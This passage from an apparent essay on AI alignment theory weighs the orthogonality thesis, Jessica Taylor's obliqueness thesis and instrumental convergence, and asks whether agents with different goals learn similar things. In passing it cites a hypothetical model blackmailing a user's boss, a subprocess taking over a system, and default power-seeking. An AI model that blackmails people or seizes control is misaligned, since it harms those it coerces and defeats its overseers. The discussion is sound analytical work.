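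This is a strong argument against independent formation, because it shows that something has to direct an agent's attention before the agent has worked out all the consequences. It is a much weaker argument against free combination, because almost any goal could direct that attention. MuZero learned which moves deserved attention from winning and losing, without examining 4 × 10^88 sequences. If its designers had rewarded losing, it could presumably have learned which moves lose. STRIPS likewise derived its search guidance from whatever goal the user typed. A paperclip maximiser, like a factory manager, would not have to remove every obstacle.

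Heylighen also claims there is zero probability that a language model would propose making paperclips out of people. But in the same paper, Heylighen concedes that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and relies on guardrails to prevent this. Learning values from human texts evidently does not rule out every harmful means to an end.

### Between orthogonal and diagonal

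In her 2024 essay *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor proposed that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values converge. This is a middle position between orthogonality, where becoming more intelligent would not tend to change what an agent wants, and what she calls the "diagonal" view, where all agents would come to want the same thing as they became more intelligent. She mainly argues against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which Arbital defends.

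Taylor argues that agents with exact probabilities and utilities are poor evidence about ordinary agents, because no one can compute what such an agent would do in a complex environment. Less capable agents have inconsistent preferences, which they tend to make more consistent as they become more capable, so their values change with their intelligence.

She illustrates this with logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It runs a market in which programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets. If a designer adds statements about how good various outcomes are, the market will revise its estimates of what is good along with its other estimates as the programs find connections between statements, even if the agent observes nothing new. The algorithm does not separate fixed estimates that count as values from estimates that count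 as beliefs.

A designer could avoid this by keeping the utility function outside the market, as STRIPS keeps its goal on a separate line. Taylor doubts that the separation would last. She points to proposed designs in which a very large search could find a subprocess with its own goals, which then takes over the system. That is a reason to think separation is hard, but it doesn't show that it is impossible. Her argument from ontological change is harder to answer, because even a goal on a separate line has to refer to something. She suggests that "paperclip" is a natural category for minds near the human level but a less natural one for much more intelligent minds.

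Taylor guesses that values are only 3 degrees from the diagonal, which would mean almost complete convergence, but she admits that it is unclear what question this answers. None of her arguments supports a figure so close to convergence. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further and rejects the assumption that a goal as crude as making paperclips would survive open-ended reflection. Everitt's realistic agent keeps its goal, but it never makes a mistake in choosing, so it provides little evidence about bounded agents. In a comment on Taylor's essay, Wei Dai replied that aligning AI matters as much as ever unless all superintelligences end up with the same values.

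### Why different goals can lead to similar knowledge

Even if goals guide learning, agents with different goals may learn much the same things, because most knowledge has many uses. The robot whose goal is dryness and the robot whose goal is speed both need a street map, an estimate of their battery life and some idea of how people react to a robot at the door. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* treats gathering information as an instrumental goal that agents with very different final goals share, for reasons close to Good's. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) quotes Bostrom's more general claim that many agents are likely to pursue any means that would help with a wide range of final goals.

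Good's result, however, is about free information, and a bounded agent has to give up something for all of its information. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection about power. The claim that power would be useful for many goals is much weaker than the claim that agents will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Likewise, nearly every agent has a use for knowledge, but that doesn't mean each will acquire nearly all of it. When the two robots can take in only one bit per trip, one learns about the weather and the other about the market, and their daily observations have nothing in common.

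The overlap in what agents learn should grow as their goals become more ambitious. A robot with one parcel to deliver needs few facts. A machine that wanted to make paperclips for a thousand years would need physics, engineering and accurate predictions of what people will do, and so would a machine that wanted to count every grain of sand on Earth. Each has only one final goal, but it would require so many different subgoals that the machine would need something like the broad competence in the world-model theorem. Their knowledge would then differ mostly in details useful to only one of them. The sand counter would know how many grains there are on Boracay, which the paperclip maker would have no reason to find out unless it wanted to use the sand.
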